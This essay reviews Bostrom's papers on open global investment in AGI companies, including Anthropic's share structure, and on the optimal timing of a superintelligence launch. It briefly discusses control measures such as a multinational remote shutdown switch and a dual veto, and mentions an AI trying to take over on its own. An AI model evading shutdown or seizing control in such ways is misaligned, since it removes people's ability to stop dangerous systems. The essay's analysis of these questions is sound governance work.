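Shareholders would gain from dividends and rising share prices, governments from taxes, and customers from the products. Bostrom describes two versions without choosing between them. In OGI-N, several companies compete, which would probably be better for customers. In OGI-1, there is a single company, and the government helps it get ahead, for instance by letting it buy competitors and restricting their access to chips.

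Much of this already existed when Bostrom wrote. Companies led the development of AGI, and anyone with a brokerage account could buy shares in Alphabet, Meta or the main chip makers. The proposal adds the government's promises to leave the company alone, an invitation to rival states, a link between votes and responsible AI, and ways to make the promises hard to break.

The most unusual of these is a remote switch. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular messages to the company's American data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the data centres down.

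### Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat

Bostrom compares OGI with three alternatives. In a Manhattan Project for AGI, the US government would run the work itself, as it did for the atomic bomb. A CERN for AGI would be a laboratory run jointly by many states, like the one that operates the Large Hadron Collider. An Intelsat for AGI would be more like a company owned by governments. The original Intelsat built a global satellite network, and its member countries had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use.

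OGI is the easiest to start. Private investors can pay for it, whereas the alternatives would need enormous sums from governments. The people who run AI companies would rather accept new shareholders than a state takeover or a publicly funded competitor. An international project would also need a treaty, which could take years to negotiate.

A CERN for AGI has a particular problem with secrecy, because it might be very dangerous if someone took home an AI before it had been made safe. Physicists from all over the world can work together because it hardly matters if someone takes home a discovery about particles. Bostrom also doubts that an international laboratory could move as fast as a company.

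On fairness, Bostrom mainly compares open global investment with nationalisation. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is about 0.89 for the world's wealth, and he guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for shares. If an AGI project were nationalised so that Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned it in equal parts and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, making ownership of the project more unequal than ownership of shares.

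The comparison is a useful reply to anyone who assumes that a government project must be fairer, but it makes OGI look better than it should. It treats ownership of an AI company as if it were spread as widely as share ownership in general, when founders, employees and early investors usually hold a lot of the company. The coefficient also doesn't show who gains. An American with no savings would own a small part of a national project but none of AGI Corp, while a farmer in Malawi with no savings would own none of either. Bostrom acknowledges that poor countries would have very little influence per person under OGI, but he replies that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, and that governments or charities could buy shares on behalf of people there.

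Intelsat does better in this respect, because every member state is entitled to a place in it. Bostrom adds that people might find it more dignified for a collaboration between governments to bring humanity into a new era than for an American corporation to do so. Intelsat's members could also keep their profits, whereas most of the tax on AGI Corp would go to the United States.

None of these models would stop others from building AGI, just as Intelsat did not stop the Soviet Union from setting up a rival network, Intersputnik. Some rival proposals try to solve this problem. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) calls for a single international facility, along with a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, which borrows heavily from Intelsat, argues that most of the benefit comes from giving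 an international project a monopoly and preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

Bostrom thinks countries are unlikely to find the political will for such a monopoly, and that if they did, they might also be willing to give up their own projects for an American company open to investment from all of them. But he concedes that China might close its projects for a joint body and not for an American company. This concession is important because, if safety requires a single developer, China's agreement matters most, and China may find OGI harder to accept than a joint body.

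### Would rivals with shares race less?

Bostrom hopes that OGI would make foreign rivals a little less inclined to race or to sabotage the leader. The argument has four steps:

1. Rival states and their elites can buy a substantial stake in the leading company.
2. They trust the host government to let them keep it.
3. The stake makes the leader's success better for them, and sabotage more expensive.
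4. They care enough about this to change what they do.

A large state could afford a 20% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion. It would cost $300 billion, and China has over $3 trillion in foreign reserves. Private stakes for the elite are more of a problem, because a general with a fortune in American AI shares has a conflict of interest, and a government that took security seriously would try to stop him from owning them.

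The second step depends on American law and politics, and is weakest for the countries most likely to race. *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, has a useful model for the third step, in which teams skimp on safety to finish first.

In one model, two teams know each other's abilities. Each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, and every bit of care slows it down by the same amount. The faster team wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the other team wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between them.

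If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses care *s*, the other team could just overtake it by choosing care of *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would also be *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better whenever *es* is greater than Δ, so the most care the leader can choose and still stay ahead is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the most care it can choose is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

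If the rival owns 20% of the leader and wants money and power equally from AGI, an American victory gives it a fifth of the money and none of the power, or 0.1 of what it wants. Enmity then falls to 0.9, the leader's level of care can rise to 0.22, and the chance of disaster falls only slightly, to about 78%.

The result is better if AGI creates so much wealth that a fifth of it is almost as good as all of it. An American victory would then be worth nearly 0.5 to the rival, and the leader could take twice as much care as before. This fits Bostrom's view that people would need only a small share of the universe to live very well. But he doubts that such prospects would seem realistic enough to reassure anyone beforehand, which is one reason he wants people to own shares in AGI companies.

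*Racing to the Precipice* also points to a risk in OGI. In its model, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and publicly traded companies have to disclose more than private ones. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) worried that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly information about capabilities could tighten the race, although he favoured openness about safety methods and goals. OGI opens a company's ownership without opening its technology, but the capabilities a company describes to investors in its prospectus may still alarm competitors.

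The fourth step is the most doubtful. An attack that cut the company's value by 10% would cost the owner of a $300 billion stake $30 billion. That might deter a state from casual sabotage, but it would hardly deter one that believed a rival's AGI threatened its survival. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners. Bostrom agrees that shareholding is "certainly not enough" at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects. He thinks it could tip the balance if everyone came to see racing as extremely dangerous, but fear of that danger would then be their main reason for stopping.

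### A pension fund and a person with no savings

Suppose a pension fund with 100,000 members and $10 billion puts half a percent of its money, $50 million, into an AI company worth $1.5 trillion. If the company's value rises twentyfold to $30 trillion, roughly a year's output of the American economy, the stake becomes worth $1 billion. The gain is $950 million, or $9,500 per member. If the company had also issued one new share for every four existing ones to pay for computers, the stake would be worth only $800 million.

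This is a good return on a small bet, but the other 99.5% of the fund is in companies that AGI might ruin. If those investments fell by 10%, the fund would lose $995 million, which would wipe out the gain. The fund would need a larger stake to be properly insured.

A person with no savings and no pension gets nothing directly, though some money could still reach them through taxes. If the company made $1 trillion a year in profit and paid the full US corporate tax of 21%, the government would collect $210 billion, about $620 for each American. If the government gave 1% of that to the rest of the world, split equally, each person outside the US would get 27 cents a year. Someone who had lost a job to the company's products could easily be worse off, though cheaper goods and medicines would make up for some of the loss.

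Private generosity might do more. Bostrom suggests that in a world of astronomical wealth, one slightly generous owner could provide for everybody. The company in the example resembles Anthropic, whose seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares and have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If the share price rose twentyfold from the $83 at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the pledged shares would be worth about $2.2 trillion, or roughly $270 for each of 8.2 billion people. But charities rarely divide money equally among everyone, and people would have no right to receive any of it.

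Many investors also get in too late for the largest gains, so open investment should begin early if it is supposed to spread them. A LessWrong commenter reports turning down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. Anthropic (2025) announced a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, in a funding round whose investors included the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar. By the time the general public could buy shares, in November 2026, the company was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The price of a single share rose by less than these figures suggest, because new investors had added money and received new shares.

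The same commenter objects to rewarding founders and early investors at all because, in the commenter's view, they made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replies that these people invested their time and money under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He would allow an extra 10% tax on, say, incomes above $1 trillion, but considers a rate close to 100% incompatible with OGI. The range between those rates is wide, so how much people without shares receive would depend more on tax policy than on who was allowed to invest.

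### Anthropic's shares: profits without control

When Bostrom wrote the paper, Anthropic was still private, and an appendix explained why a company like it might wish to stay so. It would have to disclose more, its founders might lose control, and it would have to tell Wall Street analysts why it had given up billions of dollars for the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious. He suggested multiple share classes as one solution. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed in October before selling shares to the public, creates five:

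| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
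| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

This structure almost completely separates profits from control. People who buy class A shares own part of any future gains, but Lichtenberg reports that, according to the filing, they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The founders could keep a director even if every class A holder wanted that director removed.

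Public shareholders' votes could matter in two situations. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the vote, the class F share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the class A votes. The class F share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders left at the company, though the trust would still keep its majority of the board.

The trust exists to balance profit against Anthropic's public mission, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

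Anthropic comes closer to OGI on who may invest. It planned to let individual Europeans buy shares (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*) and appointed a platform to reach investors in Britain (Law360, *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*). It also considered reserving up to 20% of the offering for individuals (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*). But it sold only 1.127 billion shares, about 6% of the company (Anthropic, 2026), so even the full 20% would have given individuals little more than 1% of Anthropic. About another 5% belongs to its Public Benefit Fund, which fits Bostrom's hope for charitable shareholders.

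Anthropic's founder control fits Bostrom's model, which allows class C shares for founders. But it conflicts with his view that both profits and votes should "ideally" be widely distributed, and with his claim that people anywhere could gain some say in AGI by buying voting shares. Anthropic is not unusual in this. Lichtenberg notes that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Founders who fear what AGI could do have a particular reason to keep control of their company away from strangers, so open investment will probably spread money much more widely than control.

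### What foreigners may own

No general American law stops a foreigner from buying a few shares in a listed company. But the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, can block a purchase that would give a foreigner control. Under a 2018 law, it can also review smaller investments in companies with critical technology if they come with a board seat, access to confidential technical information or a part in important decisions. It does not normally review a purely passive holding of up to 10% of the votes.

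Companies that do classified work for the government face further rules. Bostrom explains that officials may cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. Export controls apply to technology rather than shares, but showing technical details to a foreign shareholder can count as an export. Sanctions can exclude some investors completely, and China restricts its own residents' purchases of foreign shares.

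A retired teacher in Lyon could therefore own shares in AGI Corp under existing law, but the Chinese government could not expect to buy a 20% stake with ordinary voting rights, which is the kind of stake a rival would need to feel reassured. Bostrom recognises that investors from unfriendly or sanctioned countries might need special waivers. A US president would have to defend these to voters who saw AGI as a weapon.

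Owning shares in a company also does not guarantee access to its products. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic warned investors that new American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. An investor in Shanghai might then profit from an AI she was forbidden to use. Bostrom admits that a host government may restrict exports of its best AI, and that rival countries would then have reason to build their own even if they trusted the host to respect their shares. Dividends would not help those countries much if they feared falling behind militarily.

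### Whether the host government would keep its promises

Foreign shareholders would rely on the United States when it had the most to gain by cheating them. In the August version, Bostrom adds an appendix arguing that property rights would protect them better than a treaty would.

His main example is the atomic bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Once the bomb existed, Congress passed the McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from technology it had helped develop. Treaties ratified by the Senate are stronger, but American courts give priority to later acts of Congress. A foreign country that loses its rights this way has no remedy in those courts.

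The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreigners can sue under it. Bostrom mentions exceptions, such as the losses of Japanese Americans interned during the Second World War, but thinks their rarity and the controversy around them show how strong the protection is.

He is probably right about ordinary shareholders in friendly countries. Rival countries have less reason for confidence because, as Bostrom notes, emergency laws let a president freeze foreign assets. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A frozen share still belongs to its owner, who can't sell it or collect the dividends. China would have to expect a freeze in a serious conflict, which is when its stake would be most needed to keep the peace.

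The constitutional protection also covers shareholders' money better than their control. If the government nationalised AGI Corp and paid the market price, shareholders would be compensated but would lose their say in AGI. They would also miss any later rise in value that the market price did not already reflect.

Bostrom also suggests guarding against confiscation by giving influential people a reason to object to it. Weapons manufacturers protect themselves partly by spreading their factories over many political districts. AGI companies will employ few people for their size, and voters may blame them for unemployment, so they need other political support. Confiscation would be harder if many politicians held shares and millions of Americans held them through their pensions. This is more convincing than the corresponding argument about foreign rivals, because domestic shareholders can vote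 and lobby in the country that would confiscate the shares.

But the same people would have a reason to object to safety rules that lowered the share price. Another LessWrong commenter makes this point about investors in Anthropic, who would personally lose a lot of money by supporting a regulation that hurt the company. Data centres abroad and foreign switches create a similar problem. They are meant to stop a government from seizing the company out of greed, but overseas data centres could also let the company keep operating after a frightened government had ordered it to stop. Bostrom wants the state to be fully able to regulate AGI Corp but unable to seize it, and he doesn't explain how to prevent seizure without also weakening regulation.

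Another objection is that OGI needs reliable courts and property rights, which are weaker for foreign investors in China, the second most likely home of a leading AGI company. Bostrom replies that this makes a Chinese version of OGI less likely but no less desirable. His reply is consistent, but it weakens the claim that the model is geographically neutral.

### Shareholders, speed and safety

Shareholders might also press a company to hurry. Bostrom expects their interests to be broader than usual because AGI would change the world they live in, and their dividends would be no use to them after a catastrophe. This is true, but a catastrophe would harm everybody, while only shareholders would collect the profits. Owning shares should therefore make a person more willing to accept the risk.

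Selling new shares also gives companies money for faster work. According to Anthropic (2026), the company sold about 1.1 billion shares in its offering and existing owners sold fewer than 24 million, so the company raised almost $92 billion before fees. A commenter on Bostrom's paper suggests that countries could buy shares in publicly traded companies only from existing shareholders, which would spread ownership without giving the companies more to spend. This would work less well for a company that had not yet gone public.

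Anthropic's founders have enough control to ignore impatient shareholders, which helps if they want to be careful, but they still face pressure from competitors to hurry. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the company's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it claims it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow down unilaterally. OGI-N would not remove this competitive pressure.

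Some readers concluded that Bostrom was content to let companies do as they liked. He answers that governments would regulate them, and that the model offers a "dual veto" because either the company or the host government could stop a dangerous AI, whereas only the government could stop one in a state project. He thinks this could also make it harder for a small group to use AGI to seize power.

Giving both the company and the government a veto over launches is better than having one veto only if they judge independently. Suppose each would stop a dangerous launch half the time. Together they would stop three in four if their judgements were unrelated, but might stop little more than half if the government relied on tests by the company's own staff. In Algon's summary of the model, *Open Global Investment* (2025), the government backs the companies' efforts to create AGI while enforcing the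 safety rules. A regulator that wants its country's company to win may be slow to use its veto. If there are several companies, one company's refusal to launch also doesn't prevent another from launching.

Bostrom also sees a difficulty in the speed of AI development, since regulations take a long time to write. He compares governing an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, to running a military campaign, where commanders have to decide as events unfold. He suggests regular meetings between the company and senior officials, government staff inside the company, or a formal partnership. A closer relationship would make the two vetoes less independent and OGI more like the state project it is supposed to improve on.

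Bostrom grants that the model does not particularly address an AI that tries to take over on its own, which he considers a problem for every form of governance. The paper also does not address whether anyone should build AGI at all. He told a commenter who wanted development to stop that alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) seemed to him more likely than a shutdown.

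## When to launch superintelligence, judged by the interests of people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, published in February 2026, Bostrom asks whether people should launch superintelligence at all and, if so, how long they should wait. His paper on open global investment, published seven months earlier, had not addressed this question. He concludes that even a high risk of killing everyone is often worth accepting. He thinks it would in many cases be best to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it to full use.

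These conclusions depend on a person-affecting stance, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people, here the people now alive. An impersonal stance also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom leaves the impersonal stance for another paper, which he says he may never write. He also sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as simulations, aliens and the cosmic host, because he thinks they would obscure some simpler points, though he thinks they matter.

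### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares AI development to heart surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without the operation. People who want to stop AI development sometimes compare it instead to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book in favour of a global ban on advanced AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it; about 170,000 people die every day.

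His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. Suppose people have *L* years left on average without superintelligence and *M* years with it, and that a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching gives them (1 − *x*)*M* years on average, which is more than *L* when *x* is less than 1 − *L*/*M*.

Bostrom uses 40 years for *L*, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median person is a little over 30. He uses 1,400 years for *M*. In rich countries, roughly 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. Someone whose risk stayed at that level would live about 1,400 more years on average (1/0.0007). Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would stop and reverse ageing, so that everyone had this low risk. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

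He considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and diseases. But the 97% figure depends almost entirely on the assumption about ageing. If people gained only 20 years, for a total of 60 left to live, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Bostrom later told a reader that it would be "highly misleading" to call a 97% risk acceptable based on this model. The model shows only when average life expectancy goes up. He thought this worth pointing out because some opponents of AI had implied that even a modest risk would lower life expectancy.

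### Waiting for safer AI

A heart patient might put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. Similarly, people could delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer, though some would die in the meantime.

A simplified calculation, not Bostrom's own, shows the trade-off. Suppose 1% of people die each year and a launch today would have a 20% risk of killing everyone. If the launch is delayed by a year, 1% of people die before it. Four in five of them would have survived a launch today, so the delay alone lowers the average person's chance of a much longer life by 0.8 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than about 0.8 points a year. A year's wait would be worthwhile if the risk fell to 18%, but not if it fell only to 19.5%.

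Bostrom's model is similar but also counts the years people live while they wait. He assumes that safety work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks. With 40 and 1,400 years, *m*₀ is 2.5% and *m*₁ is about 0.07%. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%. Starting from 20%, this takes eight months, and starting from 50%, a little over nine years.

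Very fast and very slow progress both favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. If it removes 90%, the wait is only 1.7 years, because the job is soon done. If it removes 1%, people should launch at once, because waiting would achieve so little. Waits of several decades are best only when the risk starts extremely high and falls slowly. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, for example, the wait is about 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3 years, an error that a reader found by rerunning the model.)

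The annual death rate of 2.5% is too high for a delay of several years. Bostrom gets it by assuming that people with an average of 40 years left face the same risk of death every year, but most of them will die towards the end of that time. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. That rate will rise as these people get older, but 1% is a much closer estimate for such a delay. Using 1% in the same formula, with a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, lengthens the best wait from eight months to more than eight and a half years.

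The exact launch date also makes surprisingly little difference to life expectancy. Even with the 2.5% death rate, someone facing that 20% risk could expect about 1,121 more years if the launch came after eight months and 1,094 if it came after five years. The longer wait shortens life expectancy by a little over 2% but lowers the risk of extinction at launch from nearly 19% to 12%. Most people who care at all about anything besides their own lifespan would probably accept that exchange.

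### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

Bostrom adds three complications to the model, one at a time. The waits in this table are his, and the now-or-never limits follow from his formulas.

| Model | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Wait if risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk starts at 50% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk starts at 50% and falls 1% a year |
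|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

The break-even risk of 97% is based on the assumption that people care as much about their lives in the year 3000 as about next year. Discounting means caring less about something because it is further in the future. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for only about 5% of a year now. The 1,400-year life is then worth 33 present years and the 40-year life 18, so the longer life is less than twice as good as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as good. This lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 44%, a larger change than either of the others makes.

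Bostrom, who had already written a book about what life might be like after a successful launch, then supposes that it would be twice as good as life now. This makes people want to launch sooner, but making that life even better has a limited effect. If the risk was above about 34% and falling by 10% a year, people would do best to wait however good life after launch would be, because surviving to experience it would matter most.

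Bostrom's last complication is that ten extra years are probably worth more to someone who would otherwise live to 30 than to someone who would live to 1,390. Few people would toss a coin for a doubled lifespan if the alternative was immediate death. He models this using a formula economists use for risk aversion, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from health research. People in the model refuse the coin toss, but they would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the value of their remaining life. Most people seem far more cautious than that. The research was also about ordinary lifespans, so it may be a poor guide to choices involving centuries.

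Even in this more cautious version, the best time to launch can come while the risk of extinction is still high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches 21%. If it falls by 1% a year, the best time is at 48%, and if it falls by 50% a year, at 4%. The speed of safety research therefore matters far more than the choice between these formulas, and nobody knows how to measure that speed.

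### Priority to the worse off

Some people have more to gain from an early launch than others. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, and someone whose life is miserable has less to lose. Bostrom points out that on a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, this is a reason to launch sooner, though he does not quantify the effect.

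The argument depends on who counts as worse off. Old people have less life left, and Bostrom doesn't think that having already lived longer weakens their claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a drug that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just for having lived less. Bostrom prefers to look at the years a person has left or the total length of their life, and in rich countries both measures mostly favour the old.

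On another view, years beyond about seventy add little to a life. This would favour the young and a much longer wait. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unappealing because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would remove. He also cites evidence that very old people still value more life. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

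His case for the poor is weaker. He notes that they tend to have fewer years left than the rich, even though poor countries have younger populations. But they gain from an early launch only if the treatments reach them. A reader on LessWrong, where *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also appeared, asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. The world's average life expectancy would rise by a little over four hours. Bostrom leaves such questions out of the paper. Yet whether the poor gain anything could depend on who owns the company that builds AGI, which was the subject of his previous paper.

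### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, people can launch AGI whenever they like. Bostrom's more realistic version separates the time until AGI exists from any pause between then and full deployment. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can only work on weaker systems and on theory. Afterwards, they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail, and use its abilities in their research. Bostrom expects rapid safety progress at this point, a "safety windfall", followed by slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

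In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months of the pause and 25% for the following year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% for five years, and to 2% after that. A risk of 20% would fall to about 10.5% in the first sixteen months. At a steady 5% a year, the same reduction would take more than twelve years.

If AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause is 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, nine months for 20%, sixteen months for 50% and five years for 95%. Many of the answers in Bostrom's table are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. These are the times at which he assumes that progress slows down, so his assumptions largely determine the length of the pause. It makes sense to wait while researchers are learning quickly, but nobody can use the model to predict how long that will last.

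Bostrom also considers the case where people could speed up AGI's arrival. If AGI is ten years away, the starting risk is 20% and safety progress is 5% a year, the best choice in his model is to get AGI immediately and pause for sixteen months, launching nearly nine years ahead of schedule. He calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that AGI should be reached quickly and followed by a pause before launch.

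Bostrom's advice to pause before launch has better support than his advice to hurry until then. He assumes that researchers would gain as much from studying the system however quickly they built it. But if they rushed, they might have fewer tools and trained people ready for that work, and their rivals might be closer behind. Bostrom also says that the arrival date would be harder to change than the pause, and that small changes to the pause would probably matter more.

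He also considers tests that give some information about how dangerous a system is. In this version, people begin by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. As a simpler example, suppose a system is equally likely to have a 10% or an 80% risk. It would have a 90% chance of passing in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, so after one pass there is an 82% chance that its risk is 10%.

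With tests, the best plan is to launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad, rather than to set a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from a year and a half to three years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, which is far from certain in a company with competitors a few months behind.

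### The people left out

The same reasoning gives a very different answer from an impersonal stance, which counts everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* took that stance and argued that even a small cut in the risk of extinction was worth a very long delay. The deaths that weigh so heavily against delay in the timing paper are a tiny part of the total when future people are counted.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considered the timing for humanity as a whole. In this model, humanity should launch once another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by only as much as other catastrophes would lower it. If those catastrophes have a 0.1% chance each year of wiping out humanity, and the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. Binder was still surprised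 at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors would have reason to accept a higher one.

The impersonal case for waiting depends on delay lowering the total risk, which it tends to do only if the risk from AI is high compared with other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superintelligence could reduce most of those other dangers, so a delay leaves people exposed for longer to things like engineered diseases.

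Many readers objected to leaving future people out. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, the charity that had served as the initiative's fiscal sponsor, compared the stance to being willing to kill others to avoid dying, which he called "deeply sociopathic". He argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone alive became infertile but lived happily until death. He was sure they would call it a catastrophe, although on a strict person-affecting view nobody would have lost anything.

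Bostrom answered that he does not consider this stance correct and would not endorse it overall. He thinks its implications are still worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible view. When ethics is complicated, he wrote, philosophers may have to "isolate and analyze one element at a time". He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people in the distant future. Another reader agreed and cited a survey in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

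These replies justify writing the paper but do not make its conclusions a good guide to what people should do. The answer changes even if people care less about future generations than about themselves. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from eight months to eleven years, and they could still expect to live another 1,008 years. If they would give up half, the wait was at least 28 years in every case Bostrom had considered.

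Habryka was also right about some of the wording. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), mentions the person-affecting stance only after stating outright that superintelligence is more like surgery than Russian roulette. Bostrom repeats the comparison in his conclusion without qualifying it. From an impersonal stance, surgery is a poor comparison, because a patient who dies on the operating table does not take all her possible descendants with her.

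### An operation on eight billion patients

Jan Kulveit, who had led a forecasting project at FHI, objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves the decision to a utilitarian planner and gives the patient's wishes no place, though a heart patient can refuse the operation. Kulveit argued that counting healthy years of life leaves out other things people may want, such as for the world to continue or for their children to grow up.

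Bostrom replied that a doctor can work out the risks and benefits of an operation without deciding whether the patient has it. Likewise, he wanted to set out what people stand to gain or lose, whoever makes the decision. He discusses love for one's family in the paper, but concludes that its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents'.

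The patient analogy fails because a launch affects many people, whose interests differ. If the risk is 20%, then under the rule of thumb an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying each year should wait only while the risk falls by more than four percentage points a year. A healthy 20-year-old should wait as long as it falls by more than about 0.06 points a year. Any launch date between the two would force one of them to accept a risk for the other's benefit. Bostrom recognises this conflict but does not propose who should settle it. Some people, for religious or other reasons, would not want a thousand-year life.

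Another reader found a disturbing implication in a footnote where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population who die at launch. In the simplest model, killing just under 97% of people for certain would then be worthwhile if the rest could live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find this monstrous, although in one way it is better than an equal risk of killing everyone, because the survivors could have descendants.

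Bostrom answered that the model leaves out how benefits are distributed, and that there may be reasons to treat going out and killing people differently from allowing technology to progress. His first point is fair, and his more elaborate models give somewhat lower limits, though none of them covers whose agreement would be needed. His second is less convincing, because launching a system with a known chance of killing everyone is also an action.

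### Doubtful lifespans

When a reader called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had chosen it somewhat arbitrarily, as an illustration. Nobody has yet reversed ageing in a human, and even if it is possible, superintelligence might need a long time to do it. If people have a 10% chance of living another 1,400 years and a 90% chance of living only another 60, the average is 194 years, and the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 79%. Adding 3% discounting lowers it to 19%. A reader who doubts that people will live that long and also cares less about the distant future therefore gets a much more cautious answer than the abstract suggests.

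A reader with the username cousin_it pointed out that the people in control of a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models include only success and immediate death. If people thought a badly managed launch could leave them worse off than dead, they would want a lower risk before going ahead, and living for 1,400 years would make such an outcome worse.

Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom considers a medical breakthrough that lowers the death rate before launch to the level he expects afterwards. If AGI were available today with a 50% risk, such a breakthrough would lengthen the best pause from sixteen months to more than six years, or to fifteen years with a discount rate of 1.5%. But he never estimates how likely the breakthrough is, though he covers the possible rates of safety progress in great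 detail.

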